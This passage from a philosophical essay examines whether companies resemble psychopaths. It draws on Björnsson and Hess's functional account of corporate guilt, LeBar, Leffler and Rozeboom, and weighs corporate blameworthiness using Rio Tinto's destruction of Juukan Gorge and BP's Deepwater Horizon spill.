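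Rich accepts that knowledge and responsibility fragment in companies, but thinks that Wolgast overlooks an opposite effect. Members of an organisation who see a fellow member do wrong have a responsibility, as members, to make it known within the organisation, whereas people who see a neighbour do wrong do not necessarily become responsible for it at all. Joining a company therefore connects people to acts that they could otherwise have ignored. Rich concludes that companies have strong tendencies to do wrong but are structurally neutral, and that the fault lies mainly in the business ethos of capitalist societies, for which the company is the preferred vehicle.

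The argument about membership is only partly convincing. Employees may well have a duty to speak up, but that doesn't mean they will tend to do it, and a company's structure could impose the duty while giving everyone good reasons to ignore it. The managers who kept the secret at Olympus had such a duty for nearly twenty years. The two forces would balance only if companies made speaking up about as easy as looking away, which many don't.

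Limited liability is also hard to describe as neutral, since it can reward owners for gambles whose losses fall on other people. That incentive exists whatever anyone's ethos, but only if there are owners who want the gain. A charity with limited liability has the same protection but no owners to profit, so it has less reason to gamble. Rich is right that the legal form alone does not produce the danger, which comes from combining it with the pursuit of profit.

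This is a serious problem for the claim that the corporation is sociopathic by nature, though not for the milder claim that large profit-seeking companies often behave badly. Bakan could answer that he is talking about business corporations, whose legal duty to shareholders is part of what they are. But that duty leaves managers enough freedom that Ashdown and Brill can follow the same law and treat the stream differently. Comparing companies with other kinds of business would test the claim better than arguing about their nature. If Rich is right, partnerships and family firms that share the same business culture should do about as much harm as companies of similar size and wealth in the same trade, and companies in a different business culture should do less. If the corporate form is to blame, a family firm should become more ruthless after it incorporates, even if the same people keep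 running it in the same town.

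## Whether a company can care about harm or feel guilt

Ashdown, the paint maker that filed away the report of dead fish, showed no remorse. That would make it something like a psychopath only if a company could feel remorse, since anything incapable of remorse also shows none.

In a passage quoted by Chartered Accountants Worldwide, the philosopher R. E. Ewin writes that companies "have no emotional life" and so cannot care about things in the way a virtue requires. The same argument would also mean that Ashdown is not psychopathic.

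Companies might still be capable of something that works like remorse. Besides being painful, guilt keeps people thinking about what they did and pushes them to make amends. A functional equivalent of guilt would be a state with the same causes and effects, whether or not anybody felt it. If companies can have such a state, some may have it while others don't, and the ones without it would be more like psychopaths than like objects, which can't have it at all.

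### Guilt described by what it does

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, argue that companies can have a functional equivalent of guilt. They start with beliefs and desires, which are easier to attribute to companies. A belief responds to evidence and guides action, and a desire sets a goal to act on. Their example is Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals, which holds that new products are a good way to increase profits and aims to be both profitable and environmentally responsible. When its board members decide to produce steel additives, they reason from these commitments, whatever their private views. Acme would probably weaken its environmental goal if the clean way of making the additives turned out to be very expensive, and it would give the goal more weight if customers loved the clean version.

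Acme's commitments therefore play the same role as beliefs and desires. Björnsson and Hess think that acting rationally requires only states that play this role, so they leave open whether the commitments are beliefs and desires in every sense.

They then treat guilt and indignation in the same way. Philosophers call these emotions reactive attitudes, along with resentment and others that people use to hold one another responsible. According to Björnsson and Hess, a guilty person typically:

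1. believes that they are to blame for something bad, because they showed ill will or too little regard for others;
2. keeps their attention on that fact;
3. feels sadness and regret, perhaps mixed with anger at themselves;
4. is ready to express this, to accept treatment that would otherwise be disrespectful, and to compensate the victims;
5. is ready to change;
6. does all this at least partly because of the wrong itself, and not only for some advantage.

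Indignation is the counterpart of guilt. An indignant person blames someone else, is ready to rebuke or punish them, and tends to calm down if they show guilt and are willing to change.

A company can pay compensation and publish an apology, but it is less clear whether it could be moved by its own wrongdoing rather than by the threat of a lawsuit, or whether anything in it could keep attention on the wrong when other business was pressing. The philosopher Paul Russell compares people who lack moral emotions to people who cannot feel fear. Someone without moral emotions may know that they have done wrong, as a fearless person may know that a cliff is dangerous, but the knowledge doesn't move them as it should.

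Björnsson and Hess continue Acme's story to show how a company could manage both. A competitor, B-Corp, publishes a detailed accusation that Acme's new production line has polluted the river beside its plant. There is an outcry, a quick internal investigation suggests that the accusation has merit, and the board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, donates to environmental causes connected with the river, and starts the long, expensive work of assessing the damage before cleaning it up. Meanwhile, many employees become more careful with chemicals without consciously deciding to, and their colleagues encourage them, until such care becomes normal at Acme.

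None of this requires any employee to feel guilty. Some may think the accusation is false and carry out the new policy anyway, just as they would carry out a plan to sell steel additives that they expected to fail. The company keeps their attention on the river the same way it keeps it on profit, through methods such as promotions, penalties and training. It can also give more authority to people who are good at spotting moral problems.

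Victims often want a wrongdoer's guilt to hurt. Björnsson and Hess deny that guilt has to hurt, but add that a guilty company goes through something comparable to pain, because its new values conflict with its old plans and habits and it wants to end the conflict. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because new accounting software can also cause turmoil that a company wants to end, and that turmoil would not comfort the people the company had harmed.

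### Guilt and a show of guilt

Most of what Acme does could also be public relations. The donations are highly publicised, and a company that cared only about its reputation would want to be seen cooperating with everyone for a while. Rio Tinto's apology for Juukan Gorge and the departure of its executives are similarly ambiguous because both followed a public outcry.

Björnsson and Hess distinguish real guilt from feigned guilt by what triggers the response. Acme's guilt is real enough if it compensates people because it believes that those responsible for harm should do so, even if it may first have adopted that belief to protect its image. They point out that human consciences may also have evolved because they were useful, and nobody concludes from this that all human guilt is feigned.

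We can look for guilt in cases where it would lead a company to act against its self-interest. Suppose Acme later discovers an old leak at another site, and nobody outside the company knows about it. Cleaning it up would cost $3 million. If Acme keeps quiet, it has a one in ten chance of being found out and having to pay $10 million, so silence costs $1 million on average. A company that was only managing its image would say nothing. A company with the equivalent of guilt would report the leak, or at least somebody inside would have the standing to insist on reporting it and a fair chance of succeeding.

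A company that feels guilt should also change its production line as well as its brochures, and keep paying for the clean-up after the newspapers have lost interest. It should respond to evidence about its own responsibility. In the last part of the story, Acme's consultants find that B-Corp polluted the river and accused Acme to avoid the blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess present this response as the equivalent of indignation, but it is a poor test of sincerity, because an innocent company gains by publishing such findings whatever its motives. A better test would be how Acme responded if a confidential report confirmed that it was responsible after the public had come to believe it was innocent.

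A single act would prove little about whether a company feels guilt. Acme's directors might report the hidden leak because they were unusually afraid of being caught, and a company that felt real guilt might still hire a publicist. But if a company made amends only when people were watching, over many years and under several boards, that would be evidence that it was protecting itself rather than acting from guilt, as Björnsson and Hess's critics suspect of all companies.

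Björnsson and Hess claim that if describing beliefs and desires by their roles is enough to show that companies are rational agents, the same method shows that companies can have what matters in guilt. They accept that some readers will find corporate guilt absurd and conclude instead that companies aren't agents at all. They also admit that not every company has the necessary mechanisms. In a footnote they mention Bakan's view that many companies fit the profile of a psychopath, and their theory gives that view a clearer meaning than Bakan did. A company would fit the profile if it had beliefs and goals and could develop something like guilt, but had never done so or had dismantled it.

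### Whether the feeling matters

As Shoemaker explains, the American philosopher Michael McKenna thinks of holding someone responsible as a kind of conversation in emotions. Resentment is a demand for good will, and the person who receives it has to understand that demand and be able to answer it, perhaps with guilt. McKenna thinks that only someone who can resent others is fit to be resented, because the same emotional capacity lets people grasp moral reasons. In 2006 he was extremely sceptical that companies, as they actually are, could take part in such exchanges.

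Björnsson and Hess answer that a company can use its employees' understanding. If Acme's complaints department knows what an angry letter from a fisherman means, and Acme's procedures get that knowledge to people who can act on it, then Acme can respond appropriately. This addresses the worry about grasping reasons, at least for companies with such procedures, but it doesn't fully address the worry about conversation, because the fisherman may want an answer from someone who feels sorry.

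LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, develops that point from a real apology. In 1944 and 1945 several hundred American prisoners of war worked in Mitsubishi's copper mine at Osarizawa in Japan. They had heat for only two hours a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador apologised to "many people", prisoners of war among them. Many of the former prisoners who had come to hear the apology turned their backs and left, including James Murphy, who had worked in the mine. In 2015 Murphy, barely fit to travel, went to Los Angeles and met seven Mitsubishi representatives in private, among them the senior executive Hikari Kimura. They apologised for specific wrongs, such as withholding food, water and medical treatment, and Kimura spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Then all seven stood and bowed from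 the waist. Murphy accepted the apology and said he had not expected so much feeling.

LeBar finds it hard to imagine a functional equivalent of that bow. Björnsson and Hess ask what a feeling could add if a company had already responded to its wrongdoing in all the right ways. LeBar replies that they are considering only the wrongdoer. The executives' feelings mattered to Murphy and were part of why the apology worked when the ambassador's had failed.

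He also thinks that Acme's indignation is too narrow, because Acme is angry about a wrong done to itself, whereas people are also indignant about wrongs done to strangers, such as a dictator's victims in a country they have never visited. This objection seems weaker. A company could have a policy of refusing to deal with anyone who uses forced labour, even at a loss, though few may do so.

LeBar does not conclude that companies are incapable of remorse. He borrows Peter French's suggestion that a company's rules might make certain employees' expressions of feeling count as the company's own, much as they make a manager's signature count as the company's order. In LeBar's view, Mitsubishi in effect appointed the seven executives to feel remorse on its behalf. Without that authority, their bow would have been strange, because the abuse of Murphy took place long before they joined the company.

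This would make companies very different from psychopaths. A company with no feelings can borrow them from anyone it authorises to speak for it. LeBar remarks that a psychopathic entrepreneur could not do the same, because the entrepreneur and the business are not separate enough for anyone else's feelings to stand in. A cynic will object that a company could choose the executives who show the most emotion, and LeBar's account needs some way to exclude this. The obvious way is to check whether the company's later decisions match the remorse, which returns to the functional test.

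LeBar is probably right that Murphy wanted more than reassurance, since Murphy was old and had no further dealings with Mitsubishi to worry about. Still, Murphy may have valued the feeling mostly as evidence of commitment. LeBar mentions the economist Robert Frank's theory that emotions help people cooperate because they are credible signs of commitment. Seven executives who can hardly speak for shame are unlikely to be planning to deny everything later. If the feeling contributed only that evidence, a binding or very expensive promise might do instead.

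### Zombies and psychopaths

The philosopher Olof Leffler attacks the functional approach more directly in *Zombies Incorporated*. He thinks companies are like philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that work exactly as people do but have no experiences. Companies behave as if they had beliefs, desires and perhaps guilt, but in his view they have no mental states at all, because a mental state has to be one that its owner could experience.

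Leffler's main argument is that companies don't have minds like a human being's, because anything with such a mind deserves a certain kind of moral concern and companies don't deserve it. In one of Leffler's examples, a president has to settle a dispute over a 5% pay rise. The workers' desire for the money and the companies' desire to invest it are equally strong, and nothing else depends on the decision. Leffler thinks it obvious that the workers' desires matter more. In another example, a government is morally allowed to close down a coal company that pollutes more than its share and spreads misinformation about the climate, but not to kill a man who does as much damage with his car.

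These judgements are hard to reject, and they count against anyone who thinks that a company's welfare matters as much as a person's. They count less against Björnsson and Hess, who deny that being able to act morally gives a company interests that others must protect. Leffler agrees that the argument leaves the question of moral agency mostly open. Baddorf goes further, arguing that because groups are not conscious, they have no minds and cannot be accountable for what they do. Accountability is one important form of moral responsibility.

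A few philosophers think some groups might be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, since it is a complex physical system that processes information and responds to its surroundings. Leffler takes this as a sign of how little anyone understands about why brains are conscious. Bryce Huebner, who is more open to group minds, suspects that experience may need much faster and richer connections than those between people in an organisation. It seems safer to guess that Rio Tinto is not conscious, though nobody has a test that would settle the question.

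Even if Leffler is right, a zombie is not a psychopath. A zombie copy of a kind person would visit sick friends, apologise when it was late and lie awake after hurting somebody, all without feeling anything. A psychopath has experiences, including pleasure and boredom, but lacks much of what guilt and pity do in other people. Companies are probably all zombies, so it is no criticism of a particular company to say that it feels nothing. The criticism has to be that the company lacks the effects of guilt and pity, which outsiders can investigate. On this reading, the film's criterion of an incapacity for guilt would fit some companies and not others.

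### Caring because it pays

Many people accept that companies sometimes behave well but doubt that they ever do it for anyone's sake. In 2020, after the Black Lives Matter protests, the software company Salesforce promised to double the number of Black employees in its leadership, train all its staff about bias within a year and spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom asks whether a company deserves credit for acts like these or is only protecting itself from criticism that might cost it money.

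The philosopher Tim Dean suggests in his article for Chartered Accountants Worldwide that people might politely ignore a company's motives if they like the results. Rozeboom thinks motives matter because people depend on companies and have to decide how far to trust them. A company that treats its customers well only while doing so is profitable will stop when it no longer is, and its customers would want to know that in advance.

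He begins with two imaginary people who help others. Charity enjoys helping the way someone else might enjoy baking bread. Carey doesn't especially enjoy it, but she helps because she cares about the people she meets. Both respond to the fact that someone is in need, but Carey deserves more credit. Charity treats the people she helps as chances to pursue a hobby, and she may go on helping someone who would rather be left alone.

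Carey, unlike Charity, has direct concern for others, which Rozeboom describes by its role in decisions. Someone who cares about another person understands what it is like to be in that person's position, keeps track of threats to their well-being, and wants to remove those threats for their sake. Carey probably also feels anxious or relieved on other people's behalf. Rozeboom thinks such feelings matter to observers mainly because they are usually a sign that a person has this understanding, attention and desire to help.

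A company could build the same role into its procedures. In his example, a dairy company developing a new cheese does more than safety law requires to investigate how the cheese will affect consumers. It checks whether a normal amount fits into a healthy diet, whether the packaging encourages people to eat too much, and whether farms in the supply chain pollute the places where people live. The company also has a rule against seriously considering any plan that significantly harms its consumers, unless the harm is necessary to spare some other group a comparable harm.

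Rozeboom's rule has no exception for profit. Concern of this kind constrains the company's other aims, and the rule is much stricter than what most companies practise. He does not claim that any actual company meets it. He also allows mixed motives, so the dairy company may hope to make money from its cheese, as long as the procedures that protect consumers helped to produce the decision and carry it out.

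The company can respect the consumers even if nobody who works there cares about them. Rozeboom describes a similar case in which executives adopt a rule that protects contractors' personal decisions. The chief executive thinks it will encourage innovation, and the finance director wants fewer contractors to leave. Their subordinates follow the rule because their bonuses depend on it. On Rozeboom's view, the company can still respect its contractors, because the rule makes it take their decisions seriously even when doing so isn't profitable.

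The phrase "because it pays" covers two kinds of company. One adopted its rule because it expected the rule to pay, but now applies it even when it doesn't pay. The other's rule is to protect people only when that is cheaper than being sued. By Rozeboom's standard, the first company can care about its customers and the second cannot, although the two might behave identically for years.

Rozeboom considers the worry that a company whose employees obey a rule for their bonuses cares only by accident, since they would hardly object if the company dropped the rule. He replies that changing the rule would change the company's motives, but that people's motives can change too, and credit for an act depends on the motives behind it at the time.

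That seems right about credit for a single act, but it is less reassuring about a company's character. Unlike a person, who can't decide to stop feeling guilty, a board can drop its concern for consumers by a vote. Rozeboom recognises the distinction between act and character, and says that someone with a bad character may occasionally act from a good motive. If a company's members are all indifferent, its concern may not survive a bad year. Employees who do care make it more likely to survive, since they will complain, leave or leak information when the company tries to drop it. Björnsson and Hess similarly expect a company's guilt to be deeper when its members share it, though they don't think sharing is necessary.

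Rozeboom also argues that Björnsson and Hess don't explain why the parts of guilt they keep, those that help an agent to act rationally, are enough to make a company blameworthy. His own answer is that when people expect good will from one another, they most basically want to count in one another's decisions. This describes well what Ashdown denied the people downstream. Murphy may have wanted something more, since he had already survived Mitsubishi's decisions and could gain little from counting in later ones.

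### What people think companies feel

Psychologists and philosophers have also studied how ordinary people judge these matters. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Among people who read this version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said he had helped the environment intentionally.

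The chairman is equally indifferent to the environment in both stories, but people treat his indifference as something close to an intention when the result is bad. Many Labs 2, a replication project that reported its results in 2018, repeated the experiment with thousands of people in many countries and found the same asymmetry. This may help explain why critics move so easily from saying that a company ignored a harm to saying that it was cruel. However, the experiment tested judgments about a chairman, who has feelings, rather than about his company.

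In a 2008 study, Knobe and the philosopher Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural various sentences about companies sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. A sentence stating that a company regretted its recent decision scored about 6, but one stating that it was feeling regret scored less than 3. They concluded that people readily credit groups with thoughts but not with experiences. However, the two sentences also differ in that only the first specifies what the company regretted. The philosopher Adam Arico later found that people were more willing to accept sentences about a group's feelings when they came with some context.

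Björnsson and Hess cite research in which people were somewhat willing to ascribe experiences to companies, though this differed considerably between cultures. They add that these people may have been thinking of the employees. For example, someone who says that a bank is terrified may only mean that the bankers are.

In a 2015 paper whose title calls corporations cyborgs, Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found that people see companies as able to think but not to feel, and that companies therefore make people angry when they do wrong but get little sympathy when they are victims. People seem to think that the ability to plan is enough to make someone a villain, but that only those who can suffer can be victims. The popular image of a psychopath is also a clever planner who feels nothing, so people will easily compare companies to psychopaths.

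A survey of people's opinions can't establish whether a company has experiences. It also can't decide between Björnsson and Hess's view of guilt and Leffler's, because both can explain why people talk as they do. It is better evidence about apologies, since whether a victim accepts one depends partly on what the victim thinks the company is capable of. People who doubt that a company can feel regret are likely to be unmoved by a written statement of it, and may believe the statement only when someone like Kimura delivers it in person.

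## Whether a psychopathic company could be blamed

People who call a company a psychopath usually mean to condemn it. But some philosophers think psychopaths deserve less blame than other wrongdoers because they cannot grasp the moral reasons against what they do. If these philosophers are right, showing that a company is a psychopath would give people a reason to blame it less.

Criminal courts do not accept psychopaths' deficits as an excuse. Godman and Jefferson, in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, contrast this with the view of many philosophers and legal experts that these deficits should excuse psychopaths from moral responsibility. *The criminalisation of corporate psychopaths* (2023), which is about executives rather than companies, explains that psychopaths cannot use the traditional English insanity defence because they seem to have the knowledge and understanding that the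 law requires. Moral blame seems to require more than knowing the rules, though that may be enough for a conviction.

### The case for excusing psychopaths

A sympathetic person can often see at once that a joke has humiliated someone, but a person without sympathy or guilt may not notice or may not care. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji, whose argument Schwenkenbecher summarises, holds that emotional insensitivity can weaken or even destroy this moral perception. Haji thinks people who have lost it may not be responsible for ignoring moral reasons, because they cannot recognise those reasons or cannot react to them.

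Neil Levy reached a similar conclusion in 2007 from a test psychologists had devised for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. In 1995 the psychologist Robert Blair gave the test to a small group of imprisoned psychopaths, who did not reliably draw the distinction. Levy inferred that they see hurting people as merely against the rules, like parking on a double yellow line. If so, they would deserve only the blame that goes with breaking a trivial convention.

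This evidence is weaker than it first looked. Blair's prisoners said that even breaches of convention would be wrong if the authorities allowed them, while one would expect people who think all rules are mere conventions to say the opposite. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed. A later team removed that incentive by telling participants that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and psychopaths then sorted the acts about as well as anyone else. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, replies that this version only tested whether they could predict what most people would say. An anthropologist could pass the same test about a community while rejecting its morality.

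Levy also uses the anthropologist in a second argument, which would work even if psychopaths know the rules. He thinks blame should depend on what an act expresses. An anthropologist who breaks a mistaken local taboo shows no contempt for morality, because the taboo never gave the anthropologist a moral reason. There is a real moral reason not to hurt someone, but to a psychopath, doing so is like breaking the taboo. Levy concludes that the psychopath deserves much less blame than an ordinary offender who saw the reason and ignored it.

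Levy adds that many psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future. They may not understand what it means to live a life with plans, and so be unable to intend the harm of ruining one. One psychopath whom Hare interviewed felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. Levy admits that this argument may not cover the successful psychopaths whom Babiak and Hare call "snakes in suits". The argument fits a mining company even less well, because such a company plans decades ahead.

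Other philosophers think psychopaths know enough to be responsible. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols suggest that someone without empathy could learn about morality in other ways, and that knowing an act is against the rules might be enough for some responsibility. Philosophers who base blame on the attitude behind an act go further, because they think complete disregard for a victim deserves blame.

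It is also doubtful that psychopaths are incapable of making moral judgements. Sackris argues in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that two decades of research have failed to confirm this. Researchers have traced the supposed defect to many different parts of the brain. A 2022 analysis of 25 brain-imaging studies did not find the reduced amygdala activity that an earlier analysis had reported, although the two analyses had 16 publications in common. Sackris thinks that people use one general capacity for judgement on both moral and other questions. If so, moral judgement could hardly fail by itself.

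Sackris's doubts matter to the excuse, though they do not refute Levy, whose anthropologist has no brain defect and still does not feel bound by the local rules. The excuse requires that psychopaths cannot see other people's suffering as a reason. If they can but don't bother, they are as blameworthy as anyone. The same question arises about a company, and the Juukan Gorge inquiry produced unusually detailed evidence about what one company was able to see.

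### What Rio Tinto knew

Rio Tinto applied under Western Australia's Aboriginal Heritage Act of 1972 for permission to damage the rock shelters, and the state granted it. At that time not even experts knew how important the site was. The permission's conditions included a detailed archaeological survey and the removal of any movable artefacts. The survey, done in 2014, showed how exceptional the shelters were and how long people had occupied them.

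By then Rio Tinto had made its decision, and its procedures didn't require anyone to reconsider. After archaeologists removed the artefacts, the company's systems showed the area as cleared. In 2018, the company missed another chance to change its plan.

The people who understood the survey worked in Rio Tinto's Communities function, which dealt with cultural heritage and traditional owners. They had too little contact with the people who planned and ran the mines. A review by the company's board found that this had created a "blind spot", and that as staff came and went, operating and senior managers had lost track of where the shelters were and why they mattered. The parliamentary committee added that heritage staff had no clear way to take a concern to the executives in London.

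In May 2020 the PKKP learned that the blast was imminent and asked Rio Tinto to stop or delay it. The company's heritage staff then asked their colleagues to stop loading explosives, but workers loaded more of the holes after that request.

The chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, told the committee that he had not known the significance of the shelters until the day of the blast. The committee found this difficult to believe and said that, if it was true, two senior executives had allowed him to remain in "a state of deliberate ignorance". Schwenkenbecher thinks it fairly plausible that top executives did not know the details of one site, but she says they should have made sure the company could use what it knew.

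The committee also wrote that Rio Tinto knew the value of what it was destroying and "blew it up anyway". Those words would fairly describe one person who reads a survey and then sets off the blast. But according to the company, the people who had read the survey and the people who could have changed the plan were different people. The heritage staff's last request weakens this defence, because by then someone on the operating side had heard the warning and the loading still continued.

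The blast was bad for Rio Tinto too. The company had to restore the shelters as far as possible and abandon the planned expansion, which cost it millions of dollars in revenue.

### Members who feel and units that don't talk

Schwenkenbecher considers two grounds for excusing psychopaths, their lack of moral emotion and their irrationality, and argues that neither excuses a company.

She accepts that a company probably has no feelings, but its members do, and their feelings can draw its attention to things it would otherwise overlook. She borrows the philosopher Michael Brady's account of group emotion, in which a group is angry when its members are angry, know that the others are too, catch the feeling from one another and endorse it. In 2015, staff at the University of Western Australia reacted with this kind of anger to a planned research centre led by the Danish economist Bjørn Lomborg.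 The vice-chancellor withdrew the offer, saying that the university had not predicted such a passionate reaction.

Schwenkenbecher believes that the university made a better decision because of the anger. Lomborg's supporters would disagree, and she accepts that collective outrage is fairly rare and can be mistaken. More generally, she argues that individuals make a company's decisions, and as long as they have ordinary moral feelings, those feelings can influence what the company does. She makes an exception for groups that consist of psychopaths or give psychopaths' judgements too much weight.

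Juukan Gorge shows that this argument needs the condition Björnsson and Hess attached to their imaginary company Acme, which is that what employees understand must reach people who can act on it. Rio Tinto's heritage staff presumably had ordinary feelings, and they were worried enough to ask for a halt, but the company acted as if nobody had been worried. A company could employ thousands of kind people and still be as insensitive as Haji's psychopath if it kept the relevant ones out of its planning.

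The comparison with psychopaths' irrationality deals with this problem more directly. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Gary Watson think psychopaths do not care whether their beliefs fit the evidence or one another. Schwenkenbecher finds something similar in large organisations. A university may praise critical thinking in its brochures while treating its philosophy department as a luxury. Organisations can also be inconsistent in a way no individual can, when one department lacks information it needs and another department has. Rio Tinto, for example, had the information that should have stopped the blast but could not act on it.

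Schwenkenbecher argues that this does not excuse the company, because psychopaths have a disorder that is not their fault, while Rio Tinto's failings were avoidable and of its own making. The parliamentary committee thought these failings arose because the company did not take Aboriginal heritage and the interests of traditional owners seriously enough. If so, she concludes, Rio Tinto made itself irrational deliberately or at least recklessly, and cannot use its irrationality as an excuse.

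The argument is persuasive in Rio Tinto's case. Glynn Cochrane, who wrote a book on anthropology in the mining industry, reports that in the 1990s the company's staff seemed to respect local communities and did not treat them as problems. If Rio Tinto could do this then, it was probably still capable of it in 2020.

### When the company did not choose its structure

Schwenkenbecher blames a company for the way it is organised, so the argument works only if the company could have organised itself differently. Lawyers and philosophers reason similarly about individuals and call this tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is to blame for the earlier decision to drink before driving. *The criminalisation of corporate psychopaths* applies this to an executive who knows they have been diagnosed with psychopathy and still helps to decide, without independent advice, how the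 firm will dispose of its toxic waste. The executive may be unable to see what is wrong with dumping it in a lake, but is to blame for taking part in the meeting.

Tracing requires that the person knew at the earlier time what they were doing and that they shouldn't do it. This is harder to establish about a company. Nobody at Rio Tinto seems to have decided that its mine planners should be ignorant of heritage surveys, and the arrangement may have grown out of many small decisions that each looked harmless. But tracing can also cover people who have good reason to suspect a problem and choose not to look into it. After the 2014 survey, at least some people at Rio Tinto had reason to ask whether the company's plans took account of the survey's findings.

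A company that was badly organised from the beginning would be a harder case. Suppose its founders gave it procedures for pursuing only profit. The company did not choose them and never knew better, so the blame traces back to the founders. But that would excuse the company only for a while. Peter French, who argued that companies can have intentions, also proposed judging a company by how it responds after causing harm. If it changes nothing, others may reasonably treat the harm as intended. People can rewrite a company's procedures in a way that nobody can yet rewrite a psychopath's brain, so a company that carries on after repeated complaints can no longer use its founding as an excuse.

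The law could also prevent a company from improving. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm point out in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* that a legal system that gave complete priority to shareholders might limit how far a company could change its procedures. If directors had no choice, the legislators would deserve most of the blame. Rio Tinto cannot use this defence, because the heritage law allowed the blast but did not require it, and did not require the company to keep its heritage staff away from its planners. Companies also help to shape the laws they follow, and a company that had campaigned against a stricter law could hardly blame its conduct on the weaker one. Western Australia passed a new heritage law in 2021 and repealed it in 2023, partly because of a backlash from industry.

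Competition is a more common excuse. Suppose ten quarries sell identical stone and each makes a profit of 1 on every load, while a proper heritage review would cost 2 a load. If only one quarry introduced the review, it would lose 1 on each load and eventually close. The quarries could avoid this by agreeing on a common standard, or the state could impose one.

If competition makes it impossible for a quarry to stay in business without doing harm, the quarry can still close. Whether it deserves blame for staying open depends on how bad the harm is. Most people would forgive a quarry for skipping a review that might have saved a few fragments of pottery, but not for continuing to blast when it knew that flying rock was killing people in the next village. Competition can therefore reduce a company's blame for minor harms without excusing grave ones. Competition did not force Rio Tinto to keep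 its units separate, since the separation lost it far more money than a telephone call between them would have cost.

### Blame without anger

Even if a company has no excuse, it may be the wrong kind of thing to be angry with. Shoemaker was living in New Orleans in April 2010 when BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. People were angry but could not find a suitable target. Some boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold the stations years earlier, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them.

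A company can judge and decide for itself, so it seems it can be blameworthy. But when people try to blame it angrily, there seems to be nothing to receive their anger. Shoemaker calls this a paradox. The people who run the company can receive the anger, so the paradox arises in its pure form only when a company does something wrong that none of its members endorsed or is to blame for.

Shoemaker infers the aim of anger from what makes people give it up. Psychologists have found that sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than anything else. He understands remorse as a painful awareness of what one did as the victim experienced it. Apologies and compensation matter as signs of remorse, and people tend to withdraw forgiveness if they discover that the signs were false. Shoemaker thinks a company may have a functional equivalent of guilt, but not of remorse, because it cannot take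 a victim's perspective.

Some philosophers reply that blame is a form of protest, which can succeed even if its target never understands it. An enslaved man who angrily blames a slaveholder is standing up for himself, and the slaveholder's indifference does not make the blame less fitting. Shoemaker agrees that people can protest against companies in this way. But he points out that people also blame loved ones who already respect them, and that the enslaved man's blame would have achieved more if the slaveholder had been horrified by what he had done.

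Shoemaker's own solution is that there are several kinds of responsibility, and that an agent can have one kind without the others. Attributability concerns an agent's character, meaning what it cares about and is committed to. Answerability concerns its judgement, and requires that it could in principle answer "Why did you do that?" Accountability concerns its regard for other people, which he thinks requires empathy.

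| Kind of responsibility | Fitting responses | Psychopaths | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Admiration or disdain | Yes | To some extent |
| Answerability | Approval or disapproval | Probably not | Yes |
| Accountability | Gratitude or anger | No | No, as they are now |

On this view, companies resemble psychopaths in that neither is a fitting target of anger. But a company, unlike a psychopath, can weigh reasons, explain its decisions and change its policies. The people of New Orleans could fairly demand an explanation from BP and disapprove of the one they got, but they could not expect BP to feel what they felt.

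Gunnar Björnsson objected, in line with his work with Hess, that BP might do everything a remorseful person does, including meeting regularly to consider what it should have done. Shoemaker answers that these are all decisions and actions, and that anyone who wondered whether BP was sincere would have no further fact to discover. But he concedes that sincerity may matter more than pain. If so, a company could become somewhat accountable by committing itself in advance to an automatic and very costly response whenever it does wrong. For example, a mining company might sign a contract to give up any mine where it destroyed a sacred site.

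Shoemaker says that such a commitment must not become just a cost of doing business. This will be hard to ensure, because a company that cared only about profit would treat losing a mine like any other fine. Signing the contract without being pressed to would be better evidence of sincerity than paying the penalty.

### Callous but not accountable

If companies are not accountable, "sociopathic" might still be a fair judgement of their character. Watson takes this position about psychopaths. He thinks they are cruel, because they can reflect on what they are doing and endorse it. But he also thinks it makes little sense to hold them to moral demands when they cannot recognise anyone's claims. The philosopher Dana Nelkin thinks psychopaths are not even cruel, and Talbert (2021) sets out to answer her in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*.

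Nelkin distinguishes between disrespecting someone and failing to respect them. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature whose only practical judgements are about what is tasty. If Psychlops eats a traveller, it shows no respect for the traveller's life, but it is too simple to feel contempt. Nelkin suspects that a psychopath, who cannot see other people's interests as reasons, is no more capable of ill will than Psychlops.

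She also compares cruelty with kindness. A psychopath might enjoy seeing other people have a good time, and so often help them have one. Nelkin would not call this person kind, because kindness means doing something for another person's sake. By the same reasoning, she argues, a psychopath who enjoys other people's pain is not cruel.

Talbert replies that the cheerful psychopath is at least amiable, and that something like gratitude would be a natural response. He also imagines two people who each knowingly injure you to get what they want, without considering whether it is justified. One could have understood why it was wrong, but the other, a psychopath, could not. Both had the same awareness and motives, and Talbert does not believe that resentment is appropriate only toward the person who could have understood but never used that ability.

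A firm whose procedures give weight only to profit is a little like Psychlops, and Nelkin would say that it fails to respect the people it harms but doesn't disrespect them. But Rio Tinto, unlike Psychlops, had a whole unit of people who understood what it was doing, so even on Nelkin's strict test it is more plausibly disrespectful than a psychopath is. Shoemaker doubts whether a company can really care about anything, which is why he thinks character can be attributed to companies only to some extent. Still, a company's lasting commitments can show whose interests it takes seriously, and people can fairly feel disdain for those commitments.

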